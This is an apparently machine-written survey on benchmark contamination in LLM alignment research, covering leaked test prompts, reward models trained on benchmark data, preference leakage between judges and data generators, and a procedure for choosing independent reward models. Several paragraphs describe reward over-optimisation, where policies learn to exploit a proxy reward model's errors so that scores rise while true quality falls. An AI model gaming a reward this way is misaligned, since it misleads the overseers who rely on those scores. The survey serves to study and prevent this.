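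Singh made 2,048 families of such tasks, half in SQL and half in Python, each with an exact version and two reworded ones. For each model and programming language, Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Adapter A trained on the registry entries for half of the families, and adapter B on those for the other half. Every family therefore had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not. The exposure effect is the average difference in accuracy between them:

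exposure effect = average over families of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the unexposed adapter)

Both accuracies are for the same family, so its difficulty cancels out. Any general effect of the additional training also cancels out, because both adapters received the same amount.

| Model and language | Adapter strength | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect (points) | Effect after paraphrase | Effect after renaming fields |
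|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 0.31 | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 0.41 | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 0.44 | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 0.28 | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

The unexposed adapters scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four values. Exposure raised accuracy in all four cases, by 3.22 to 10.66 points, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The effect was almost unchanged after a paraphrase and remained positive after Singh renamed the data fields.

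This is clean evidence that exposure can cause a gain, but the size of the gain does not transfer to instruction-following benchmarks. LeakScale's tasks are executable code rather than open-ended requests, and the model only chooses one of four values. The training data also contained the answers, in two formats with 32 copies of each. Singh applied the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength, and the two largest effects came from the two strongest settings, so the table does not show which model is more susceptible to leakage.

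The paraphrase result is also weaker than it looks, because the reworded tasks kept the original key and the model could still recognise the exact string it had learned to link with the answer. A paraphrased AlpacaEval instruction contains no such key. The confidence intervals don't account for how the effect might vary between training runs, because Singh trained each adapter only once.

### The objection that there is no answer key

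A skeptic could doubt that these findings apply to AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. LeakScale's tasks have one right answer to memorise, while a request for advice or a short story has none. On this view, a model that has seen such a request before has learned nothing it could recite for a higher score.

Research on translation gives this objection some support. Kocyigit and colleagues added test items to pre-training data in three forms: the source text alone, the translation alone, or both together. Adding both raised BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation, by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller. The source text alone, equivalent to a leaked prompt, had small and inconsistent effects. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) also traces the inflated translation scores of Bloomz, a contaminated model, to memorised text in the target language, the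 equivalent of leaked answers.

Kocyigit and colleagues also checked whether the models had become better translators in general, since test items are good training examples, by testing them on the following year's test set, which had not leaked. When the models had seen both the source texts and their translations, the average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked set than on the clean one, so most of the largest gains came from exposure to the test items. When the models had seen only the source texts, the two gains hardly differed.

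Judged benchmarks have good answers that can leak, such as the baseline's, even though they have no single correct one. If the baseline's answers leaked and a policy learned to reproduce them word for word, the judge would be comparing identical texts, and the policy's win rate would be about 50%. Qu and colleagues' Llama model reached 19.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, so copying alone would add about 30 points. A policy that memorized only the structure or main facts of a strong answer could still gain something.

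The translation results for prompts alone come from pre-training, where a model learns to continue text. Later stages of training add information about good answers, which a leaked prompt lacks. In supervised fine-tuning, a stronger teacher model often writes an answer for the policy to imitate. In preference training and reinforcement learning, a reward model can identify the better answers among several.

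In each case, the policy learns a good answer to a benchmark prompt even though no answer leaked. If the reward model and the benchmark's judge share preferences, such as scoring long answers higher, the policy also learns to produce what the judge rewards on the same prompts used in the test.

Leakage late in training can inflate final scores more than early leakage. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted German-to-English test pairs early in pre-training, with 100 copies of each, the larger model's score rose by about 70 points, but only about 40 points of that gain remained after another 100,000 training steps. Pairs inserted later caused a smaller initial rise but left a larger gain at the end. Preference training and reinforcement learning usually come last, so little training follows to weaken the effect of leakage at those stages.

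### Training on the prompts alone

Several experiments have trained models on test prompts without the answers, usually to improve the models rather than to study leakage. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with mathematics problems. The policy wrote 64 solutions to each problem, the most common final answer became the label, and reinforcement learning rewarded the solutions that matched it. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7 to 83.4 on MATH-500.

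These gains would be a poor estimate of the exposure effect, though. Training on one mathematics benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the policy had learned something more general than the answers to particular problems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) tested this with a similar method that adds one labelled example at the start. It split MATH500 randomly in half, trained models on one half and tested them on both. The models scored almost as well on the unseen half as on the half used for training, so nearly all of the gain came from familiarity with the type of task.

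The gains also depend on the model and the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that the same kind of training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 21.3 points on MATH500 but by only 0.3 on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles where its initial score was 1.5. A model that rarely finds the right answer has no useful majority answer to learn from. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that success depends on how reliable the self-generated labels are. A good external reward model could remove that limit, because the policy would no longer have to learn from its own labels.

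Majority voting can't be applied directly to open-ended requests, since two good answers rarely match. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Two Qwen policies were trained on the prompts of either HealthBench (health questions) or ResearchQA (scholarly questions). Frozen copies of the original policy wrote a rubric for each prompt and graded the answers against it, and the rubrics changed as the answers improved. After 30 passes through the prompts, GPT-5.1 graded new answers to the same prompts with the benchmarks' official rubrics.

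For comparison, they also trained each policy with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, which had the official rubrics during training. That version is close to the worst case for leakage, in which the policy trains on the test prompts and a good grader applies the test's own criteria. The table gives score changes in points. Each policy's two other benchmarks are in the same broad field as its training prompts.

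| Policy and training prompts | Own rubrics: same prompts | Own rubrics: other benchmarks | Official rubrics: same prompts | Official rubrics: other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | +17.5 | +0.9, +2.7 | +23.8 | −0.2, +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ResearchQA | +20.3 | +6.1, +0.8 | +25.4 | +4.3, 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HealthBench | +20.6 | +1.5, +4.9 | +23.7 | +0.5, +3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ResearchQA | +14.6 | +2.0, +2.1 | +21.6 | −0.6, +0.6 |

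A policy can gain 15 to 20 points on an open-ended benchmark from the benchmark's prompts alone, without reference answers, official rubrics or a stronger model, which refutes the strong form of the objection about answer keys. The gain was larger with the official rubrics, but much less of it carried over to other tests.

The gap between the same prompts and the other benchmarks still overstates the effect of exposure, because half of the other benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which give no credit for a thorough written answer. In a follow-up run, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench first, which raised its ResearchQA score from 57.3 to 64.0 before it had trained on any ResearchQA prompt. Training on ResearchQA then raised the score to 75.8. About a third of the total gain therefore came from training on HealthBench. The remaining 11.8 points combine learning about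 research questions in general with learning about these particular ones, and separating the two would require holding out half of ResearchQA from training.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how much leaked prompts affect scores on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench, the benchmarks that alignment researchers use most. Such a test would add prompts from one of these benchmarks to preference pairs or a reinforcement-learning pool, then compare the resulting policy with one trained on the same data without them. Without it, the size of the effect is unknown. The mathematics results are consistent with an effect near zero for leaked prompts alone, while the ResearchQA run does not rule out an effect of more than 10 points.

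A researcher could apply LeakScale's design to AlpacaEval by splitting its 805 prompts into random halves, adding each half to the training data of a different policy, and scoring both policies on all the prompts. Each prompt would then have one result from a policy that had trained on it and one from a policy that had not.

The test would need several training runs to detect small effects. If the two policies got different verdicts on 40% of the prompts, comparing a single pair of policies would give the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 6 points. An effect half that size would probably be missed, but it could still change the order of two training methods. So a null result from one small experiment would not justify leaving the prompts in.

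### Training on similar requests

A developer can also train on requests that resemble the benchmark's without copying them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can help on Arena-Hard. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model for 1,300 steps each. The copies differed only in the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). The rest came from Cohere's own mix of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data. A GPT-4o judge compared each copy's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

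| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came from the first 30%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues did not try to tune the mixture or the training settings, so a developer who did could probably gain more.

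The Leaderboard Illusion describes its training data as coming from a distribution similar to Arena-Hard's, so the experiment does not measure the effect of copied test items. Some copies may have been present, however, because Arena-Hard's prompts came from Chatbot Arena and the paper describes no step that removed them from the training data. Users also repeat prompts. Of those that Cohere's models received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. If 9% of Arena-Hard had leaked, and every leaked prompt had become a certain win, that would explain about 7 points of the 26-point gain. A training sample that covered many months could overlap more, but copying is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

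Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. MMLU scores are weak evidence for that, because better answers to open-ended requests need not improve multiple-choice accuracy. AlpacaEval would have been a more informative control, since its instructions come from other sources. If the win rate had also doubled there, the Arena data would have made the model a generally better assistant.

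Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, objected that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and a language-model judge, so it does not show that a model would gain as much in live human votes. That is a fair criticism of any claim about the live leaderboard, but it does not affect the result for Arena-Hard, which many alignment experiments use.

Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) defends this kind of training in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*. He distinguishes training on the test set, which he considers clearly wrong, from training on the test task, which can be a legitimate way to improve a model. If the goal is to please users, learning from as many of their preferences as possible makes sense. The unfairness arises when some developers have far more of the data than others, so he proposes releasing all of it.

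The argument is strongest for the live site, where most prompts are new and a high score means that users like the model. On a fixed benchmark such as Arena-Hard, a high score after the same training means only that the model does well on requests like those of Arena users, according to the benchmark's judge. That may be enough for a company whose customers resemble those users. But the score doesn't show that the model follows instructions better in general, or that its training method is better than another.

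A fair comparison of methods requires equal training data. In published mathematics results, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. When Wang and Heckel gave every model the same training on the test task, the average lead almost vanished, which means that most of the apparent improvement in reasoning was familiarity with the task. Models that had learned from a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage.

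An alignment experiment can therefore train on Arena conversations if every method being compared gets the same conversations and the paper limits its claim to similar requests. The benchmark's own prompts must still be removed from the training data. Near-copies are a harder case, because *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that training on semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on held-out items from the same benchmark.

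## Choosing a reward model that is independent of the benchmark and the policy

Cleaning the policy's training data does nothing about the reward model that ranks its answers. That reward model may have learned from the benchmark itself, or the policy may have spent its training learning to please it. Both may also have learned from the same third model and picked up its style. A researcher can look for these problems with three checks before scoring any answers:

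1. The reward model did not train on the benchmark's prompts or preference labels.
2. It did not supply rewards for the policy's training, and it did not label or select the policy's training data.
3. It is not closely related to the model that generated the policy's data.

Passing all three is harder than it looks, because developers often build new preference datasets from the outputs and labels of older models.

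### How RewardBench prompts got into Skywork's data

The best-documented failure of the benchmark check involves RewardBench, a test for reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. Many of the chat prompts come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so training data that overlap with RewardBench may also overlap with those benchmarks.

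In October 2024, a reward model from Skywork AI ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard. It was trained on about 82,000 preference pairs from public sources (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). About 73% of the pairs came from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. To make Magpie data, developers give a chat model an empty conversation template, and the model writes a user request and then several answers. ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled Li and Xu's training pairs, picks the best and worst answers.

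Llama 3.1 405B Instruct generated one Magpie dataset without anyone copying prompts from a benchmark, yet the RewardBench team found about 5,000 prompts in it that shared a run of seven or more words with RewardBench prompts. The matches listed in Nathan Lambert's *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* include a guessing game about the user's personality and a request to act as a generator of TikTok advertising keywords. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts. Others may have a common origin, because one of RewardBench's sources had taken prompts from Alpaca, a popular training set.

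Skywork removed 4,957 pairs and released the rest as version 0.2. Liu and colleagues also searched two other widely used preference datasets.

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. Skywork had cleaned only the Magpie dataset with the most matches, and the remaining matches were spread across the other sources. A researcher choosing a reward model should therefore check how many benchmark prompts still have a match, since the number of deleted training pairs can overstate how thorough a cleaning was.

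Lambert also broke down the 673 matches in version 0.1 by subset. The shares below use the subset sizes that Lambert and colleagues give.

| Source of the RewardBench prompts | Matches | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 233 | 447 | 52% |
| Programming problems | 297 | 984 | 30% |
| AlpacaEval | 32 | 290 | 11% |
| MT-Bench | 10 | 105 | 10% |
| Safety prompts | 65 | 740 | 9% |
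| LLMBar, a test for judges | 36 | 419 | 9% |

These shares are upper limits. Lambert's script searches each part of Skywork's data separately, so it can count the same benchmark prompt more than once. A seven-word match can also be a stock phrase from a mathematics problem or a role-play request. The deleted pairs outnumber the benchmark prompts they matched by more than 20 to one, which suggests that many of them shared only a stock phrase with a prompt.

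A team that used only public data, and had no apparent intention of training on a test, still ended up with data that matched roughly one in ten of the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench prompts in RewardBench.

### Why the scores rose after cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both Skywork reward models on the cleaned data, and the average RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them.

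Their explanation is that many of the deleted pairs taught preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. This is plausible because only the prompts had leaked. Llama wrote the answers and ArmoRM labeled them, so the reward model learned ArmoRM's preferences between answers that were not RewardBench's, and those preferences could easily conflict with RewardBench's standard. They did not examine the deleted pairs closely enough to confirm this.

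Chance is an equally good explanation, since the gains are small and uneven across the benchmark. The smaller model lost 1.1 points on the easier chat prompts (about four of 358), while the larger one lost 1.5 points on the harder chat prompts (about seven of 456). Liu and colleagues report only one result for each version, so it is unknown how much the score would vary between training runs on identical data. They also used a small validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, but do not mention doing this for the original models.

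A later test in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It scored both versions of the 27-billion-parameter model on a new benchmark with mostly unseen prompts, and the original scored 75.8 and the cleaned version 75.3. If the overlap had inflated the original's RewardBench score, the original should have done better relative to the cleaned version on the old prompts than on the new ones. Instead, it did relatively better on the new ones. Differences of half a point are too small to rule out inflation, but they make a large effect unlikely.

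So the amount of overlap is a poor estimate of inflation, because what a reward model learns from overlapping prompts depends mostly on their labels. Training on RewardBench's own answer pairs and labels would have been a far more serious leak than training on the same prompts with ArmoRM's labels. For the same reason, the benchmark check covers labels as well as prompts. A researcher who finds only prompts should still remove them, but this alone doesn't justify subtracting points from a published score.

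The Skywork team could investigate the problem because it had used public data. It did not release the data for its second generation of reward models. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found indirect signs that these models overfit to another benchmark. A reward model with undisclosed data has not passed the benchmark check, even if it scores well.

Release dates can help when a search is impossible. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released at most a month before the base model, which leaves little time for their text to enter pre-training. This rule doesn't cover preference data that a developer adds later, and a new benchmark can reuse old prompts, as RewardBench did. The rule also rarely helps with AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, which are older than almost any base model a researcher would now choose.

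### Reusing the reward model that trained the policy

A reward model trained without benchmark data can still be a bad choice if the policy was trained to maximize its scores. Those scores contain errors, so the training favors answers the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good.

Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher samples 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that answer scores 2.5 points above a typical one, but only 1.25 of those points come from higher quality, and the other 1.25 come from error.

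If a policy learns to write answers like the selected ones, the same reward model will give it a lead of 2.5 points over a policy trained on typical answers, twice the true lead. A second reward model with unrelated errors would measure 1.25 points on average. If the two reward models' errors had a correlation of ρ, the second would measure:

measured lead = 1.25 × (1 + ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, that is 2 points. Replacing the reward model therefore helps only to the extent that the new one makes different mistakes.

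Stronger optimisation can do more damage than this, because it pushes the policy towards unusual answers on which the reward model is less reliable. True quality can then fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2022 with a method that others still use. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so they used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, then trained policies against a proxy. As the proxy score rose, the gold score typically rose at first and then fell.

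*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) applied the method to creative writing. A generative reward model compares two answers and writes a verdict instead of giving each one a score. The 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as better. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. It then labelled the training data for proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some proxies gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. During training, each policy wrote two new stories for every prompt, a proxy chose between them, and the policy learned from the choice.

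Proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model on existing stories more often than verdict-only proxies did, at every size. But the verdict-only proxies produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies' gold ratings also fell as training continued. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, the policy reached a gold rating of 803 Elo and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose proxy had received no special training. A proxy's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was evidently a poor predictor of how well it would work once a policy was optimising against it.

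The gold ratings may also be unreliable. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy, trained with a verdict-only proxy, began with the same line. They also had a larger language model compare the best policies from the two kinds of training in two settings, using 40 prompts in each. With 4-billion-parameter proxies, the gold model rated the verdict-only policy 135 points higher, which on the usual Elo scale implies winning about 69% of comparisons, but the policy won only 17 of the 40 judged by the larger model (42.5%). With 14-billion-parameter proxies, its lead of 269 points implied winning 82%, but it won 25 of 40 (62.5%).

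One possible reason is that the gold model and the proxies all came from the Qwen3 family, and the gold model had labelled the proxies' training data. Raychev and colleagues say that part of the verdict-only advantage may reflect preferences shared with the gold model, though they did not test this. The larger judge was also a Qwen3 model, so its disagreement with the gold model does not show which was closer to human opinion.

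In a simulation, proxy reward models can reasonably be trained on the gold model's labels, because the gold model's scores define quality. A reference ranking is supposed to reflect quality outside the simulation, so a reward model related to the one used to train the policy is a poor source for it.

The same concern applies whenever a reward model shapes the policy, whether by giving rewards, labelling preference pairs, filtering examples or choosing the final checkpoint. It can also carry over to another reward model trained on the first one's labels. ArmoRM labelled the policy's data in Li and Xu's experiment, and it also supplied about 73% of the labels in the original training data for Skywork's first reward model. If a researcher reran the experiment and ranked the answers with the Skywork model to avoid ArmoRM, the two models' errors would probably still be far from independent.

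### Preference leakage

A reward model that had no part in training the policy can still favor it because of where the policy's training data came from. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in language-model judges. A policy that imitates answers written by another model picks up some of that model's style, and a judge related to that model may reward the style even if no benchmark item has leaked.

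"Preference Leakage: A Contamination Problem in LLM-as-a-judge" distinguishes three relationships between the judge and the model that generated the training data. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning it was fine-tuned from that model or trained on its outputs. They can also belong to the same family, like different versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from base models so that earlier instruction training would not introduce another model's style. The three generators then judged the resulting policies against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

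On AlpacaEval 2, the choice of judge decided the winner between two of the Mistral policies:

| Judge | Policy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Policy trained on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

To summarise such results, they compute how far each policy's win rate from its own judge exceeds its average from the two judges. If W_ij is the win rate that judge j gives to the policy trained on model i's answers, then:

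A_i = (W_ii + W_ij) / 2 and A_j = (W_jj + W_ji) / 2

leakage score = ½ × [(W_ii − A_i) / A_i + (W_jj − A_j) / A_j]

The policy trained on GPT-4o's answers has an average win rate of 45.95% across the two judges. GPT-4o as judge gives it 9.15 points more, or 19.9% of that average. The equivalent figure for the policy trained on Gemini's answers is 16.9%, and the leakage score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. The score is relative to the average win rate, so it looks larger than the underlying shift of about nine points, but the two judges' win rates for the same policy differ by about 18 points.

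Averaged over both benchmarks, the score was between 16% and 28% for every pairing that included Gemini, and between −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o with Llama. One biased judge is enough to produce a high score, so the score doesn't show which of the two is biased. Comparisons with human votes on 100 AlpacaEval questions suggested that Gemini favored its own policies most and Llama favored its own least. A researcher therefore can't assume from an average over all pairings that every related judge has a large bias.

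Li, Sun and colleagues then varied the relationship for the Mistral policies trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers.

| Relationship between judge and data generator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator inherits from the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator inherits from the judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
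| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Inheriting from the judge mattered almost as much as being the same model. In that test, a Mistral policy learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a new Mistral policy, which passed on the judge's influence. Checking only which model wrote the new policy's data would have missed this connection. Sharing a brand name mattered less, at least between distant versions.

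The training method also made a large difference. The average leakage score was 23.6% when the policy imitated the generator's answers, but 5.2% when the policy wrote its own answers and the generator only chose the better of each pair for DPO. In this setting, copying a model's answers transferred much more of its style than learning from its choices. However, the DPO result comes from a single fixed set of choices. A policy that trains against the same reward model for thousands of steps has many more chances to learn its preferences.

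The bias grew with the share of generated data in the training mixture, with no safe threshold. It also seems to depend on surface features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were close to guessing when asked to recognise their own policies' answers, so asking a judge whether an answer came from a related policy cannot replace checking where the data came from.

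These experiments used judges, but reward models have a similar tendency. Malik and colleagues had many reward models score eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu, an open model family derived from Llama, each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data were also more favorable to Tulu's answers. A researcher should therefore check both the base model and the preference data.

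A related reward model distorts a comparison most when it is more closely related to one policy than to another. If two training methods use the same base model and the same data, the reward model will tend to raise both policies' scores, and much of the bias cancels out. The comparison can still be unfair if one method makes the policy imitate the generator's style more closely. When one policy has learned from GPT-4o's answers and another from human ones, none of the bias cancels out, and the third check is essential.

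### What RewardBench 2 predicts

An independent reward model is useful only if it also ranks outputs well, so a researcher needs to measure its quality. RewardBench 2 is a better starting point than the original RewardBench because about 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests that people had typed to chatbots. Malik and colleagues also compared the prompts with 20 widely used language model benchmarks and made sure that none overlapped.

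This separation is meant to keep leakage from inflating two measurements at once. Suppose a reward-model benchmark borrows prompts from AlpacaEval, and some reward models have trained on those prompts. These models may do well both on the benchmark and when they pick answers on AlpacaEval. The benchmark would then seem to predict practical success, even though leakage had produced both results.

On most questions, the reward model has to pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The six subjects include factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions, such as answering without using a given letter. Even Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the best overall score that Malik and colleagues list (84.1%), got only 66.3% on precise instructions, and most of the other leading reward models scored below 50%.

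Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict reward models' performance in two practical uses. In the first, a Tulu model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The average quality of the picked answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, though the correlation was weaker for IFEval.

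For the second use, reinforcement learning, RewardBench 2 identified bad reward models but could not rank the good ones. Nine reward models with scores between about 50 and 69 all raised a Tulu policy's average on nine tests from 54.1 to around 60. Three others, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored higher, from 69 to 73, but the policies trained with them averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model used in training should come from the same lineage as the policy.

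A reward model closely related to the policy may be the best choice for training, but it is a poor choice for a reference ranking because it shares the policy's preferences. Training and ranking therefore need different reward models, and a paper should name both.

Malik and colleagues did not test whether a high score on RewardBench 2 means that a reward model ranks policies as people would, which is the most relevant question here. Across their set of 17 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on PPE's human votes. But they had deliberately trained some of those models on reversed labels, and a few very bad models can make almost any two benchmarks correlate. Zhilin Wang notes that Skywork's report on its second generation of reward models gives a correlation of only 0.03 between the same two benchmarks. The leader in their table is the reward model that Wen and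 colleagues found very weak at ordering several answers to one instruction.

The score is most useful for discarding weak candidates. Its protection against leakage is also weakening, because the benchmark has been public since June 2025 and newer reward models may have trained on it.

### A selection procedure

The evidence supports choosing two reward models in the following order, before anyone sees how they score the policies.

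1. Write down the ancestry of each policy: its base model, the source of its prompts, the model that wrote its training answers, and whatever labelled or filtered them.
2. Do the same for each candidate reward model, including the model that labelled each of its datasets. Treat undisclosed data as a failed check.
3. Reject any candidate that learned from the benchmark's labels or helped to train, label or select for the policy. If only some prompts overlap, retrain the candidate without them or leave those prompts out of the ranking.
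4. Reject close relatives of the model that wrote the policy's data, and drop candidates with low scores on RewardBench 2.
5. From what remains, pick two reward models with different base-model families and no preference data or labelling model in common.
6. Compare both with a sample of human votes on the experiment's own answers, and decide which one will provide the main ranking.

For an experiment like Li and Xu's, this excludes ArmoRM and Skywork's first generation. It also excludes the second generation, because its training data are not public. If no public reward model qualifies, researchers could realistically train one, since Liu and colleagues needed only about 80,000 preference pairs and two passes through them. One candidate would be a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer2, a smaller dataset with human labels and answers mostly from the Nemotron and Mixtral models. The researchers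 would still have to search its prompts for benchmark material. Chatbot Arena votes could supply labels for a second reward model, but not in an experiment on Arena-Hard, whose prompts came from the same site.

When both reward models rank policy A above policy B, that is stronger evidence than either ranking alone. It is still not proof, because two unrelated reward models can both favor long answers or bold text. The adjustments for length and formatting apply to both.

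When two reward models rank the policies in opposite orders, the researcher should first check the bootstrap intervals. If both intervals include a tie, the experiment is too small to separate the policies, and the opposite rankings are not evidence of a conflict. If each interval clearly favors a different policy, averaging the scores would hide the conflict. The ancestry recorded at the start may explain it, for instance if each reward model gives higher scores to the policy whose data came from models related to it. Adjusting for style or removing suspect prompts may also make the two rankings agree.

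If the conflict remains, people have to decide it. They should vote on a random sample of prompts, not just those where the reward models disagree, since both can be wrong about the same answer. If the votes are close to even, or the researcher can't collect any, the reference ranking should list A and B as unresolved and keep only the comparisons both reward models agree on.

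## Separating training prompts from benchmark prompts at the source

Even two independent reward models can produce a misleading ranking if the policies they score were trained on the benchmark's prompts. This is easiest to prevent before training, when a dataset can be dropped with little effort. The researcher first finds out where each dataset came from, then divides the remaining prompts so that none is used for both training and testing.

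### Tracing each dataset

The researcher starts by listing every dataset that any model in the experiment learns from, including the reward models' preference data, with the exact version of each. A dataset's documentation usually lists the older datasets it was built from. The researcher traces those back to original material, such as questions that someone wrote or conversations that people typed. The researcher then does the same for the benchmarks, because a benchmark and a training set that draw on the same source may share prompts.

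A dataset built from an older one can inherit leaked benchmark prompts, depending on how its developers built it. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five methods. Copying the old dataset, or having a stronger model write new answers to its prompts, preserves any leaked prompt word for word. Rewriting prompts or merging several into one changes the wording, so a later text search may miss the leak. The fifth method uses old prompts only as examples for a model that writes new ones.

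Li, Shang and colleagues automated the tracing with language-model agents that read dataset pages, papers and code repositories. Starting from 83 widely used training datasets, they mapped 430 datasets and 971 links between them. They found questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. One of those datasets, Caco-1.3M, contains 1,672 problems from the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, or 38% of the benchmark, although Omni-MATH is not among its listed sources. The problems came from two other training sets that had included Omni-MATH directly.

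Researchers can also trace prompts by hand. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this mainly to check licences for *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe for training chat models from Llama 3.1. They dropped HelpSteer2 because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared online without agreeing to their use in training. ShareGPT also raises a leakage concern. Users could have pasted benchmark questions into their chats, and a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 might have seen them.

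Finding that training and benchmark prompts share a source shows only that a leak is possible. Li, Shang and colleagues measured the overlap by comparing the text, and they acknowledge that tracing prompts to their sources fails when developers don't document them.

### AlpacaEval's five sources

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from the test sets of five earlier projects, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues list as Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, HH-RLHF, Vicuna and Koala. The first three also published training data that is still in use, so a team could train on AlpacaEval's instructions without downloading AlpacaEval.

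| Source | Related training data | What to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Its machine-written instructions, and datasets derived from them, such as Alpaca | The evaluation instructions |
| Open Assistant | Conversations written by volunteers | The test conversations, with all their replies |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's human preference pairs | The test split |
| Vicuna and Koala | No training split to remove, but chat logs such as ShareGPT may contain their questions | The test questions |

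HH-RLHF needs the most care because it is a preference dataset. A researcher who merges its training and test splits to get more pairs would add AlpacaEval instructions to the training data, along with labels showing which answers are better. Any subset used for tuning, like Qu and colleagues', should also come from the training split.

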